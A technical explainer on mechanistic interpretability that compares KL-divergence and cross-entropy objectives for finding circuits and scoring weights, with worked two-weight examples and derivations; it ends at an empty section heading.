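# Matching the original model or solving the task: two objectives for finding important subnetworks

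## What it means to score a part of a network as important

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", for example, the model GPT-2 Small correctly continues with a two-digit number above 17. Probably only part of the network produces this behaviour. To find that part, researchers remove a piece of the network, run the same text through the rest, and score the change in the output. They keep only the pieces whose removal damages the output. These pieces form a subnetwork of the original model (the trained network before any removals). A subnetwork used to explain a particular behaviour is usually called a circuit.

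The procedure belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same three steps in much of the earlier work. Researchers choose a behaviour, texts that bring it out, and a measure of how well the network performs it. They decide how finely to divide the network. Then they repeatedly remove pieces until removing any more would do too much damage. Depending on the measure, "damage" can mean that the output has moved away from the original model's output or from the right answer.

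### Removing a component

A component is any part of a network, of any size, that a researcher can remove. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that contain attention heads (units that carry information from one position in the text to another) and neurons. Researchers can remove a whole head, a single neuron, a single weight, or an edge (a connection from one part to another). At the level of detail that Conmy and colleagues chose, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

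Removing a component, which researchers call ablation, means replacing its value with another, because the layers downstream still need an input. The simplest replacement is zero. Another is the component's average value over many texts. A third is the value it takes on a different input, chosen so that the behaviour has no reason to appear. For the sentence about the war, that input could be a sentence whose first year ends in 01, so that almost any ending is valid for the second year. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, also mention random noise and propose using the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss.

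No standard has emerged for which replacement values to use, and the choice can change the result. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from another input, and cite an argument that zeros and averages push the network into states far from any that real text produces. If so, some of the damage comes from the unusual state rather than the missing information. But using values from another input can change the task being tested. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". If the second input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

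### Two ways to search

The more direct search tests components one at a time. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts at the network's output and works back towards the input. At each step it ablates one incoming edge and measures the output again. If the score worsens by less than a fixed threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out of all later tests, so the order of the tests can affect which edges remain.

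Testing components one at a time in an otherwise intact network has a different weakness, which is that a component can look dispensable because others compensate for its removal. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the attention heads of an English-to-French translation model to zero one by one. Only 8 of the 96 heads in one part of the model made a statistically significant difference to translation quality. But when they removed heads jointly from the whole model, they could take out only about a fifth before quality began to suffer, and further removals made it drop sharply.

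The second kind of search varies all the components together. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 ablates it fully, and values in between blend the two. Gradient descent, the method used to train networks, adjusts the masks while the network's weights stay fixed. It minimises the sum of the damage to the output and a penalty that grows with the amount kept. Without the penalty, the best mask would keep the entire model, as *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) notes of its own version. Raising the penalty gives a smaller subnetwork and usually more damage. Researchers commonly round each mask value to 0 or 1 at the end.

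*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) argued for training masks over edges because existing searches were slow and the gradient-based shortcuts that replaced them were inaccurate. Joint training can also account for two components that can each compensate for the loss of the other. But it gives the optimiser more freedom, so it may arrive at a combination of components that scores well and that the original model does not rely on.

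### Two yardsticks for damage

Both searches need a numerical measure of the damage caused by removing part of the network. Suppose a small model, asked to add 13 and 25, answers 48, as if it had mistakenly carried a one. It gives 48 a probability of 0.7 and the correct answer, 38, a probability of 0.2. A researcher then ablates one attention head, and the two probabilities swap. Whether that head counts as important depends on how the researcher measures damage.

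A task objective measures how well the remaining network gives the correct answer, usually by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to the correct label. By this measure the head was harmful, because ablating it made the correct answer, 38, more likely and so lowered the cross-entropy. A search for a subnetwork that adds well would therefore remove the head.

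The head is very important under a model-matching objective, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original model's. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The head is part of how the model got to 48, and removing it makes the output very different, so a search that aims to preserve the model's output keeps the head.

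Cross-entropy compares the subnetwork's predictions with correct answers and ignores the original model's output. KL divergence uses that output in place of correct answers, so researchers can compute it on any text, including text for which nobody has defined a correct continuation.

The models that researchers study often get sums wrong. Mueller and colleagues tested four models on addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits. Llama-3.1 8B got 96% of the additions right, Gemma-2 2B 65%, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B only 37%. Removing a component can also improve a model's performance. In the translation experiment of Michel and colleagues, 8 heads made a significant difference when removed, and for half of them the translation score rose.

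When the model is right and confident, its original output and the label are nearly the same, so it is easy to switch between them without saying so. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), which looks for circuits in speech models, gives the training target for one method as "the original model's output (or label)". For a model that adds as poorly as Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the two targets would differ on most of the data.

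### From compression to explanation

The task objective is the older of the two, and it came from a setting where people had little reason to preserve a network's mistakes. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error on its training data without the unit, minus the error with it. Measuring this directly required a full pass through the data for every unit, so they attached an imaginary gate to each unit, a precursor of today's masks, and estimated relevance from how fast the error changed as the gate began to close.

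Mozer and Smolensky wanted both to improve networks and to understand them, and one of their small examples shows how these aims can conflict. A network had learned a rule with a single exception. One hidden unit handled the rule, which covered fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs, and another handled the exception. The second unit received a much lower relevance score. Removing it would leave a network that a simple rule describes but that fails on the sixteenth input. Mozer and Smolensky accepted this tradeoff because someone trying to understand a network may prefer a simple version that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right. The simple version is an incomplete description of the network they had trained, though, because it omits the unit that handles the exception.

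In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied the same idea to individual weights, mainly to compress networks. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in training error from deleting it, and estimated this from second derivatives. In a network that read handwritten zip codes, they deleted about 60% of the parameters and retrained the rest with almost no loss of performance. The task objective is clearly the right one for compression, because the smaller network has to read digits as well as the original but doesn't have to do it in the same way.

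In 2019, Michel and colleagues took a similar approach to attention heads. They ranked the heads by how strongly the model's loss responded to small changes in each head's mask, then removed the lowest-ranked first. They wanted to know what a model's many heads contribute and how much computing time removing heads could save.

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) used pruning to study what BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words, had learned about grammar. They trained masks over its weights, together with a small added classifier, to predict human-made labels such as parts of speech and the grammatical links between words. A penalty on size kept the subnetworks small. BERT had never produced such labels, so there was no original output to match, and a task objective was the natural choice. Because the search itself might learn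 the task, they also ran it on a copy of BERT with its main layers reset to random values. The score for grammatical links fell from 86.9 to 54.3, which is good evidence that the trained weights held something the search could not supply. The score for parts of speech fell only from 93.4 to 87.5. Much of that task depends on the word alone, and the copy had kept its word representations.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues recommended matching the original model. Several earlier circuit studies had used the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one. Conmy and colleagues compared such measures with KL divergence to the original model and judged KL "the least flawed of all metrics we tried", but warned that results varied too much between tasks for a general verdict. They also modified the two previous methods to make them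 comparable with their own, ACDC. They removed the added classifier from Cao and colleagues' method and replaced its loss on labels with KL divergence. For Michel and colleagues' method, they also chose a metric to replace the loss. Since then, readers have not been able to tell from a method's name alone which objective it used.

Current work uses both objectives. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (November 2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero and looked for the circuits that perform twenty small Python tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They trained a mask, replaced whatever it removed with its average value, and kept the smallest circuit that reached a target task loss, normally 0.15. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability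 research, also uses the training loss to sort the connections inside a transformer into helpful and harmful ones.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead train their method to match the original model. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 rank-one pieces, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. They then trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needs on a given text. The training objective requires the output to stay close to the original model's, in KL divergence, when the pieces predicted to be unneeded are ablated in many combinations, including some chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible. However, when they study a single prediction, such as "her" after "The princess lost", they switch to cross-entropy on that one word. The model already gives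 "her" a probability of 0.586, so in this case the label is also the model's top prediction.

The one-at-a-time search can also use KL divergence. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pruning pass that allows a deletion only if the divergence from the unmodified model stays within a fifth of the divergence that full ablation would cause. Other papers, including *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) and *S^3martCirc* (2026), combine both objectives in a single loss.

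### Claims about mechanism and claims about capability

Researchers draw two kinds of conclusion from a subnetwork. A mechanism claim describes how the original model produces its outputs, including the wrong ones. For example, it might say that a particular head is part of how the model arrives at 48 when adding 13 and 25. A capability claim describes what the model, or some part of its weights, can do, such as that certain weights contain a way of adding 13 and 25 correctly. Both claims could be true of the same model.

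Researchers mainly praise a circuit for its faithfulness, the degree to which a subnetwork reproduces what the original model does. But Mueller and colleagues found that researchers use the term for two distinct goals. Some look for components that raise performance on a task, and others look for any component with a measurable effect, good or bad. Some search with one goal and evaluate with the other.

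Readers also can't infer from a circuit's objective which kind of claim will follow. Cao and colleagues used a task objective and drew conclusions about what BERT had captured, which is a capability claim. Gao and colleagues also used a task objective, but they say their quotation-mark circuit reflects how the model closes strings. As evidence, they report that performance suffers severely when the circuits are ablated and the rest of the network is left intact. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced their main results but disputes that the circuits show the model's true computations.

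## What the two objectives measure, and the term that separates them

Both objectives compare probability distributions over the next token, and an equation connects them. For a single prompt, let p be the original model's distribution, q the subnetwork's, and r the true distribution, which gives the probability that each token really comes next. When the prompt is a sum such as 13 + 25, r gives the correct answer a probability of 1, but when it is the first words of a story, r is spread over many possible continuations.

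The model-matching objective is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

where the sum runs over all tokens and the logarithm is natural. For each token, log(p/q) is positive if the token is less likely under the subnetwork than under the original model, and negative if it is more likely. KL averages these numbers, using the original model's probabilities as weights. The task objective is

CE(r,q) = −Σ r · log q

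When there is one correct answer, only that answer's term remains in the cross-entropy sum. The original model already has a cross-entropy of CE(r,p), so the damage from an ablation is the increase, CE(r,q) − CE(r,p).

KL is also a cross-entropy, apart from a constant. If p replaces r, then CE(p,q) equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p (a measure of how spread out p is). This entropy does not depend on the subnetwork, so minimising KL is the same as fitting the subnetwork with the original model's probabilities as labels. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) uses the same relation to fit a compact model to another model's predictions.

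### How the model's error enters

Writing out the increase in cross-entropy gives

CE(r,q) − CE(r,p) = Σ r · log(p/q)

These are the same log-ratios as in KL, with r as the weights instead of p. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, pointed out this difference in a study of how to delete individual weights. Since r = p + (r − p), the sum splits in two:

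CE(r,q) − CE(r,p) = KL(p‖q) + Σ (r − p) · log(p/q)

The equation is exact for an ablation of any size. The last sum, which we call the error term, multiplies the model's error on each token, r − p, by the log-ratio. If the original model gives a token too much probability and the ablation makes that token less likely, the token's contribution is negative, which can make cross-entropy rise by less than KL or even fall. If the ablation makes the token even more likely, the contribution is positive.

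When the model's probabilities equal the true ones, r − p is zero for every token and the two objectives give the same number. In practice, researchers usually have one observed label per prompt instead of r. Even for a perfect model, the error term for a single label is then not zero, but it averages to zero over many labels. Apart from this sampling noise, the objectives differ only because of the model's error.

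A model can have an error here even when its top answer is correct. If it gives the right sum a probability of 0.73, its error is 0.27. A model that is well calibrated overall, so that answers it gives a probability of 73% are right 73% of the time, could still be overconfident on some of those prompts and underconfident on others. If an ablation affects the two groups differently, their error terms may not cancel.

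The two objectives should disagree less when the original model is strong. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) patches layers between a student model and a teacher to make models of intermediate size, choosing the layers by KL to the teacher. Choosing them by perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, gave somewhat similar results, especially on classification tasks. The paper's explanation is that the two signals should be very similar when the teacher is strong.

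The two objectives also differ in whether a subnetwork can score better than the original model. As Li and Janson note, it never can on a model-matching objective, because the original model's KL is zero and KL cannot be negative. Since log x is never more than x − 1, −KL = Σ p · log(q/p) is at most Σ p · (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum when q equals r, so if the original model is not already there, some other distribution does better, and an ablation may happen to produce it.

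They also describe a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions but not its average loss. Removing the noise leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, so the task objective does not penalize the removal. KL is positive because the predictions change, and the error term in the equation exactly cancels it.

### Two weights, two rankings

The ranking can reverse even in a very small model. This one chooses between answers A and B by adding two weights, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, each multiplied by an input of 1. The total is a logit (a raw score) of 1 in favour of A, which gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731. Ablating a weight here means setting it to zero.

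| Removed | Logit | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL(p‖q) | Change in cross-entropy if A is correct | Change in cross-entropy if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ | −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| w₂ | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.083 | −0.19 | +0.81 |

Removing w₁ swaps the two probabilities. The log-ratios are +1 for A and −1 for B, so KL is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. Removing w₂ makes the model more confident in A. The log-ratios are −0.186 for A and +0.814 for B, so KL is −0.136 + 0.219 = 0.083. By this measure w₁ matters more than five times as much as w₂, whatever the correct answer is.

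Suppose the correct answer is B, so the model is wrong. Its cross-entropy is −log 0.269 = 1.31. Removing w₁ lowers this to 0.31, and removing w₂ raises it to 2.13. A search for low task loss would therefore remove w₁ and keep w₂, while a search for low KL that can remove only one weight would remove w₂ and keep w₁. The error term, which is −1.46 for w₁ and +0.73 for w₂, accounts for the whole reversal.

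If A is correct, both objectives rank w₁ above w₂. But removing w₂ lowers the cross-entropy by 0.19, because the model was right but not confident enough, while the same change counts as damage under KL.

The correct answer might also vary from prompt to prompt. If A is correct on 73.1% of prompts like this one, removing w₁ changes the cross-entropy by an average of 0.731 × 1.00 − 0.269 × 1.00 = 0.462, which is the KL. The same calculation for w₂ gives 0.083. If A is correct less than about 60% of the time, cross-entropy ranks w₂ above w₁. This can happen even when the model is right about which answer is more likely. If A is correct 55% of the time, for example, the model's overconfidence in A is enough to reverse the ranking.

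The disagreement is relatively larger when effects are small. Suppose that ablating a minor component lowers the logit from 1 to 0.9. KL is then 0.001. If B is correct, cross-entropy falls by 0.072, about seventy times as much. The positive and negative log-ratios in KL almost cancel, so KL shrinks roughly with the square of the change in the logit. The error term has no such cancellation and shrinks only in proportion to that change. For a minor component in a model that makes errors, the change in cross-entropy therefore comes almost entirely from the error term. This also matters for the gradient-based approximations that researchers often use instead of real ablations.

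This cancellation also causes a practical problem, because computers round each number before adding them. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored the edges of GPT-2 Small one at a time on completing "John gave an apple to" with the right name. With standard code and the usual 32-bit precision, 1,449 of the 32,477 scores came out negative, and 19% were either negative or off by more than 10%. The errors were in scores below about one millionth, so the 1,000 highest-scoring edges stayed the same. In the larger GPT-2 Medium at 16-bit precision, only 38% of the top 1,000 edges were correct. Computing KL directly from the logits removed nearly all of these errors.

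KL can also be infinite if rounding makes a token's probability under the subnetwork exactly zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) encountered this problem with the model Pythia-160M and reported differences in logits or probabilities instead. Its KL experiments led to qualitatively similar conclusions.

### Variants, and where each belongs

Many papers use variants of these two scores. You can classify a variant by whether the best possible score would go to a subnetwork that copies the original model, including its mistakes, or to one that answers correctly.

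**The model's top answer as the label.** *EXP-CAM* (2025), a method for explaining image classifiers, uses cross-entropy with the classifier's own top class as the label. This is a model-matching objective because it needs no correct answers, and the top class is the target even when it is wrong. However, it doesn't measure distance from the original model, since the best score goes to a subnetwork that gives the top answer a probability of 1, even if the original model was unsure. In the two-weight model the top answer is A, so removing w₂ scores −0.19, an improvement, although the output has moved away from the original. *EXP-CAM* adds a KL loss to preserve the other probabilities.

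A simpler version counts how often the circuit and the model give the same top answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does this over a set of candidate answers, separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. Agreeing with the model is the same as being correct when the model is right, but no circuit can do both when the model is wrong. The top answers can differ even when KL is tiny. If the probability of A drops from 0.51 to 0.49, KL is only 0.0008 but the top answer changes. This may partly explain why circuits found with KL still failed to reproduce many of the model's errors in the paper's tests. It can't be the whole explanation, because on the name-completion task, agreement remained lower for the model's wrong answers even when they were compared with right answers that were equally close calls.

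**KL over a few candidate answers.** KL over the whole vocabulary reflects every change in the output, whether or not it concerns the behaviour under study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Its internal values encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Ablating values that matter for any of these will affect the output. To focus on one choice, a researcher can keep only the candidate answers, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute KL on those.

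Restricting KL to two names, A and B, still gives a model-matching objective, but only for the choice between them. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.4, B 0.2 and all other tokens 0.4 in total, while the subnetwork gives A 0.04, B 0.02 and the others 0.94. A is twice as likely as B in both, so the restricted KL is zero. Over the full vocabulary, KL is 1.04 if the other tokens keep their relative proportions. So a subnetwork can match the model's preference between two names perfectly while rarely producing either.

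Researchers can restrict a task objective in the same way. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, counts an answer as correct if it outranks a fixed set of alternatives. It separately measures KL over the full vocabulary, on the grounds that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's output.

**Reversed KL.** KL is not symmetric. Conmy and colleagues use KL(p‖q), which weights each answer by its probability under the original model, and so does *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. The reverse, KL(q‖p), weights each answer by its probability under the subnetwork. Both are zero only when the distributions are equal, so both are model-matching objectives. However, KL(p‖q) gives a larger penalty when the subnetwork drops an answer that was likely under the original model, while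 KL(q‖p) gives a larger penalty when it makes an unlikely answer likely. For example, if the original model gives two answers 0.5 each and the subnetwork gives them 0.99 and 0.01, KL(p‖q) is 1.61 and KL(q‖p) is 0.64.

In the two-weight model, reversed KL gives 0.462 for w₁ and 0.067 for w₂, so the ranking stays the same, but the equation above no longer holds. Even when the model's probabilities are exactly right, removing w₂ raises cross-entropy by an average of 0.083, which equals the usual KL, not the reversed KL.

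The logit difference can serve either objective. A search can maximise it to find a subnetwork that performs the task well, or try to keep it at the original model's value to match the model, although only on this one number. In the two-weight model with A correct, the logit difference is 1. Removing w₂ raises it to 2, which is an improvement when maximising and a deviation of 1 when matching. Removing w₁ lowers it to −1, a deviation of 2.

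Mueller and colleagues build two scores for circuits on this distinction. They rescale the logit difference so that a fully ablated model scores 0 and the original model scores 1, then plot the result for circuits of increasing size. The area under the curve, called CPR, rewards higher scores, even above 1. The area between the curve and 1, called CMD, measures how far circuits are from the original model in either direction. Without w₂, the two-weight model scores 2, which is better than the original under CPR but counts as an error of 1 under CMD.

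The rescaling works as intended only if the model prefers the correct answer on average. If B were correct, the original logit difference would be −1 and removing w₂ would make it −2. The rescaled score would still be 2, so CPR would reward a stronger preference for the wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally be good at a task before anyone analyses how it performs that task.

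Matching a logit difference was also unstable in practice. Conmy and colleagues report a run of an early version of ACDC, their edge-by-edge search, in which the subnetwork's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the reference value was 3.55. When the logit difference was above the reference value, the search discarded components that it would have kept when the difference was below it, so the result depended even more on the order of the tests. KL avoids this problem because it reaches its minimum when the subnetwork's output matches the original model's. Averaging over prompts can also hide errors in the logit difference. If it is 2 too high on one prompt and 2 too low on another, the average matches perfectly. KL values can't cancel because they are never negative.

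A method can also try to match the original model's cross-entropy rather than minimise it. Laurent and colleagues define damage as the absolute change in loss, so a decrease counts as much as an equal increase. With B correct, w₁ scores 1.00 and w₂ scores 0.81, which restores KL's ranking even though the score uses the true label. A paper's use of labels is therefore not enough to identify its objective.

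Some papers use the probability of the correct answer instead of logits. This suits a task objective, but probabilities barely move near 0 and 1 even when logits change a lot. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that measuring probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. In its experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the two measures also gave different results for where in the prompt the important computation happened.

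### One label or a whole distribution

Researchers who care about the task also have a statistical reason to use KL. Li and Janson point out that for ordinary text, nobody can observe the true distribution r. Hundreds of words could follow "She opened the door and saw", but the data usually contain only one of them. The original model gives a probability for every word, and if these probabilities are close to the true ones, they carry far more information about r than that one word does. A researcher can then use them to calculate the expected loss on the prompt instead of estimating it from a single observed word.

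The two-weight model shows how many prompts this can save. Assume its probabilities are exactly right, so A is correct 73.1% of the time. KL gives the expected increase in loss from removing w₂, 0.083, from a single prompt. With sampled labels, each prompt gives either −0.19 or +0.81, and the average takes about 115 prompts to reach two standard errors above zero. For the minor component that moves the logit from 1 to 0.9, the expected increase is 0.001 and the average takes about 7,900 prompts. A search that tests thousands of minor edges would need a great many labels to tell them apart.

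The saving depends on the model being close to the truth. Li and Janson write that this assumption may be unreasonable in practice and that the two criteria may give very different results. They note that larger models have a cross-entropy more than 1 below GPT-2's on the same kind of text, so the KL divergence between the true distribution and GPT-2's must be more than 1. That is more than twice the effect of removing w₁ in the example. It is also large compared with the KL of 0.44 that Conmy and colleagues measured between GPT-2 Small and a well-known hand-made circuit for the name-completion task, although a figure for one narrow task is not directly comparable with one for text in general.

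If the aim is to estimate task loss, then the error from using GPT-2's probabilities as labels may be larger than the effects under study. This is the error term in the equation above, and collecting more prompts does not shrink it. Li and Janson suggest that a larger model's distribution would be a better substitute for r. They still prefer KL to the original model, partly because it is consistent with earlier work and partly because nobody studying the largest model has a better one to take labels from. Their most important reason is that a model may give up some performance on one kind of input to do better on others, and they want a circuit to include the components responsible.

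## How each objective becomes a score for a single weight

Measuring a weight's importance exactly requires setting it to zero and running the network again. GPT-2 Small has 124 million weights, so scoring them all this way would take 124 million runs for each batch of prompts. Researchers usually estimate the scores instead. A single backward pass, the step in training that computes how the loss responds to each weight, gives the slope of the loss for every weight. A Taylor expansion then uses the slope and curvature at a weight's current value to predict how the loss would change if the weight were set to zero.

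### The expansion for cross-entropy

Let L be the average cross-entropy on the prompts under study, g the slope of L with respect to a weight w, and h the curvature (the second derivative). Setting the weight to zero changes it by −w, so

change in L ≈ −w·g + ½·w²·h

Here −w·g is the gradient term and ½·w²·h is the curvature term. Masks lead to the same formula. If a mask value multiplies the weight, the slope of L with respect to the mask is w·g, so lowering the mask from 1 to 0 gives the same gradient term, −w·g.

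The two-weight model from the previous section adds w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 to get a logit of 1 in favour of A, which gives A a probability of 0.731. If B is correct, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit equals that probability. Both weights have an input of 1, so g is 0.731 for both. The gradient term is −2 × 0.731 = −1.46 for w₁ and +0.73 for w₂.

The curvature with respect to the logit is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, which gives curvature terms of 0.39 and 0.10. The totals are −1.07 and +0.83, close to the exact changes of −1.00 and +0.81.

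### Why KL has no gradient term

The same expansion for KL starts at the original model, where the subnetwork's distribution q equals the original distribution p. KL is zero there and can't be negative, so this point is a minimum, and the slope of a smooth function at a minimum is zero. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) gives this argument along with an algebraic one. Only q depends on the weight, so the slope of KL is

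−Σ p · ∂log q/∂w

When q equals p, each term p · ∂log p/∂w equals ∂p/∂w. The sum is therefore the derivative of the total probability with respect to w. This derivative is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 for every value of w.

The leading term is then the curvature, −Σ p · ∂²log p/∂w². By the rules of differentiation, ∂²log p/∂w² equals (∂²p/∂w²)/p − (∂log p/∂w)². After multiplying by p and summing over tokens, the first part disappears because the probabilities still add up to 1. What remains, averaged over prompts, is the Fisher information:

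F = Σ p · (∂log p/∂w)²

This is the average squared slope of the log-probabilities, with each token weighted by the model's own prediction. It is large when a small change in the weight would noticeably change what the model predicts. The score for a weight under the model-matching objective is therefore

KL ≈ ½·w²·F

It contains no correct answers. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) gives the same proof for changes to a network's internal values instead of its weights, and shows that the estimate's error shrinks with the cube of the change.

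In the two-weight model, the slope of the log-probability is 0.269 for A and −0.731 for B, so F = 0.731 × 0.269² + 0.269 × 0.731² = 0.197. The scores are 0.39 for w₁ and 0.10 for w₂, compared with exact values of 0.46 and 0.08. The estimates are rough because removing a whole weight is not a small change, but they rank the two weights correctly.

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) gives another way to calculate the same numbers. It shows that KL is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, again weighted by the model's own probabilities. Removing w₁ lowers A's logit by 2 relative to B's, which gives a variance of 0.731 × 0.269 × 2² = 0.79, and half of that is 0.39. An ablation that shifts every logit by the same amount has a KL of zero, because the changes have no variance.

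With B correct, the two expansions compare as follows.

| Removed | Objective | Gradient term | Curvature term | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Cross-entropy | −1.46 | 0.39 | −1.07 |
| w₁ | KL | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| w₂ | Cross-entropy | +0.73 | 0.10 | +0.83 |
| w₂ | KL | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The curvature is the same for both objectives, so their scores differ only in the gradient term. This term equals the error term from the previous section, because the slope of cross-entropy with respect to a token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus the true probability. The two terms are exactly equal here because the logit is a sum of the weights. In a deep network, the logits are nonlinear in each weight, so the gradient term only approximates the error term.

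The curvatures can differ in a deep network too. One term in the curvature multiplies each logit's second derivative with respect to the weight by the objective's slope with respect to that logit. *CoCurve* (2026), which prunes language models by their KL to the unpruned model, points out that this slope is zero for KL, so the term vanishes. For cross-entropy, the slope is the model's error, so the term remains.

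*CoCurve* also uses the interaction between pairs of components, a part of the expansion that single-weight scores leave out. In the two-weight model, the separate KL scores add up to 0.49, but w₁ and w₂ push in opposite directions, so the interaction subtracts 0.39. The estimate for removing both is therefore 0.10, less than for removing w₁ alone.

### Why Optimal Brain Damage dropped the gradient

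Le Cun, Denker and Solla used second derivatives of the training error to choose which weights to delete. They also left out the gradient term, because they assumed that training had already brought the network to a minimum of its error, where the gradient is zero. They ignored interactions between weights too, so the score was ½·w²·h.

This has the same form as the KL score, although it is derived from labels. If the loss is cross-entropy and the model's probabilities match the data, h and F are equal on average, so the task score also estimates KL.

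The assumption applies to the average over the training data, and a narrow task is a small and unusual part of that data. Suppose the two-weight model trained on prompts where A was correct 73.1% of the time. The slope is −0.269 when A is correct and +0.731 when B is correct, which averages to zero, so further training would not improve the model. A researcher who studies only the prompts where B is correct still gets a slope of +0.731. Similarly, a language model can be at a minimum for text in general while some weight makes it worse at two-digit sums, because the same weight helps elsewhere.

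Dropping the gradient term on such a task gives misleading scores. Without it, w₁ appears to be the more valuable weight, with a score of 0.39, even though removing w₁ would lower the cross-entropy by 1.00. The gradient term is therefore needed to measure task performance, but leaving it out is correct when the aim is to match the original model, and doing so requires no assumption about training.

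The assumption also fails for networks that have not finished training. *FedFit* (2026), which prunes and regrows connections while many devices train a network together, criticises earlier methods for reusing an approximation designed for trained networks.

### Two versions of the Fisher information

The Fisher information in the KL score uses the model's own predictions as labels. One way to estimate it is to draw a token from the model's output distribution, treat it as the label, and square the slope of its log-probability. Many pruning methods use the observed label instead, which gives the empirical Fisher. The two can be very different when the model is wrong.

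If B is correct in the two-weight model, the empirical Fisher is 0.731² = 0.53, while the true Fisher is 0.197. The gap widens as the model becomes more confident. For a model that gives A a probability of 0.99, the true Fisher is 0.0099. The empirical Fisher is 0.98 if B is correct, which is about 99 times too large, and 0.0001 if A is correct, which is about 99 times too small. Scores that use the empirical Fisher depend mostly on the prompts the model gets wrong. As *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* notes, the two versions agree when the model is calibrated on the text in use, because the overestimates and underestimates then average out.

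The empirical Fisher is not a good stand-in for the task objective either, because it squares the slope and so loses the sign that shows whether a weight helps or harms. *Less is MoE* (2026), which prunes language models with many specialised blocks, describes the empirical Fisher as the variance across examples of the first-order change in loss. It concludes that the advantage it reports over simpler scores can equally be credited to first-order pruning.

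Some methods also leave out the factor w². *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) scores groups of weights by adding up their mean squared gradients. In the two-weight model, this method would give w₁ and w₂ the same score, although removing w₁ changes the output far more.

Scoring a weight by its size alone has the opposite problem. If we double a weight and halve its input, the model behaves the same but the weight looks more important. The KL score doesn't change, because w² becomes four times as large and F a quarter as large. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* makes the general point that a score based on the size of weights depends partly on how someone chose to parameterise the model, whereas a score based on the Fisher information describes the model itself.

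### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, adapted the gradient term to edges that take their replacement values from another prompt. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs a clean prompt that brings out the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. The score of an edge is

(corrupted value − clean value) · slope of the metric at the clean value

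If the corrupted value is zero, this becomes −w·g, the gradient term for a weight. Two forward passes give the values, and one backward pass gives the slopes for every edge.

The estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with real ablations on a small model that fills in argument names in Python documentation, and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved one badly overestimated edge from its clean to its corrupted value, the effect levelled off. The estimate cannot capture this because it extends the starting slope in a straight line.

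EAP doesn't work with KL because KL's slope at the clean value is zero, so every edge scores exactly zero. Conmy and colleagues had recommended KL for circuit discovery, but Syed and colleagues had to use task-specific measures, such as the logit difference, because of EAP's approximation.

### Averaging gradients along a path

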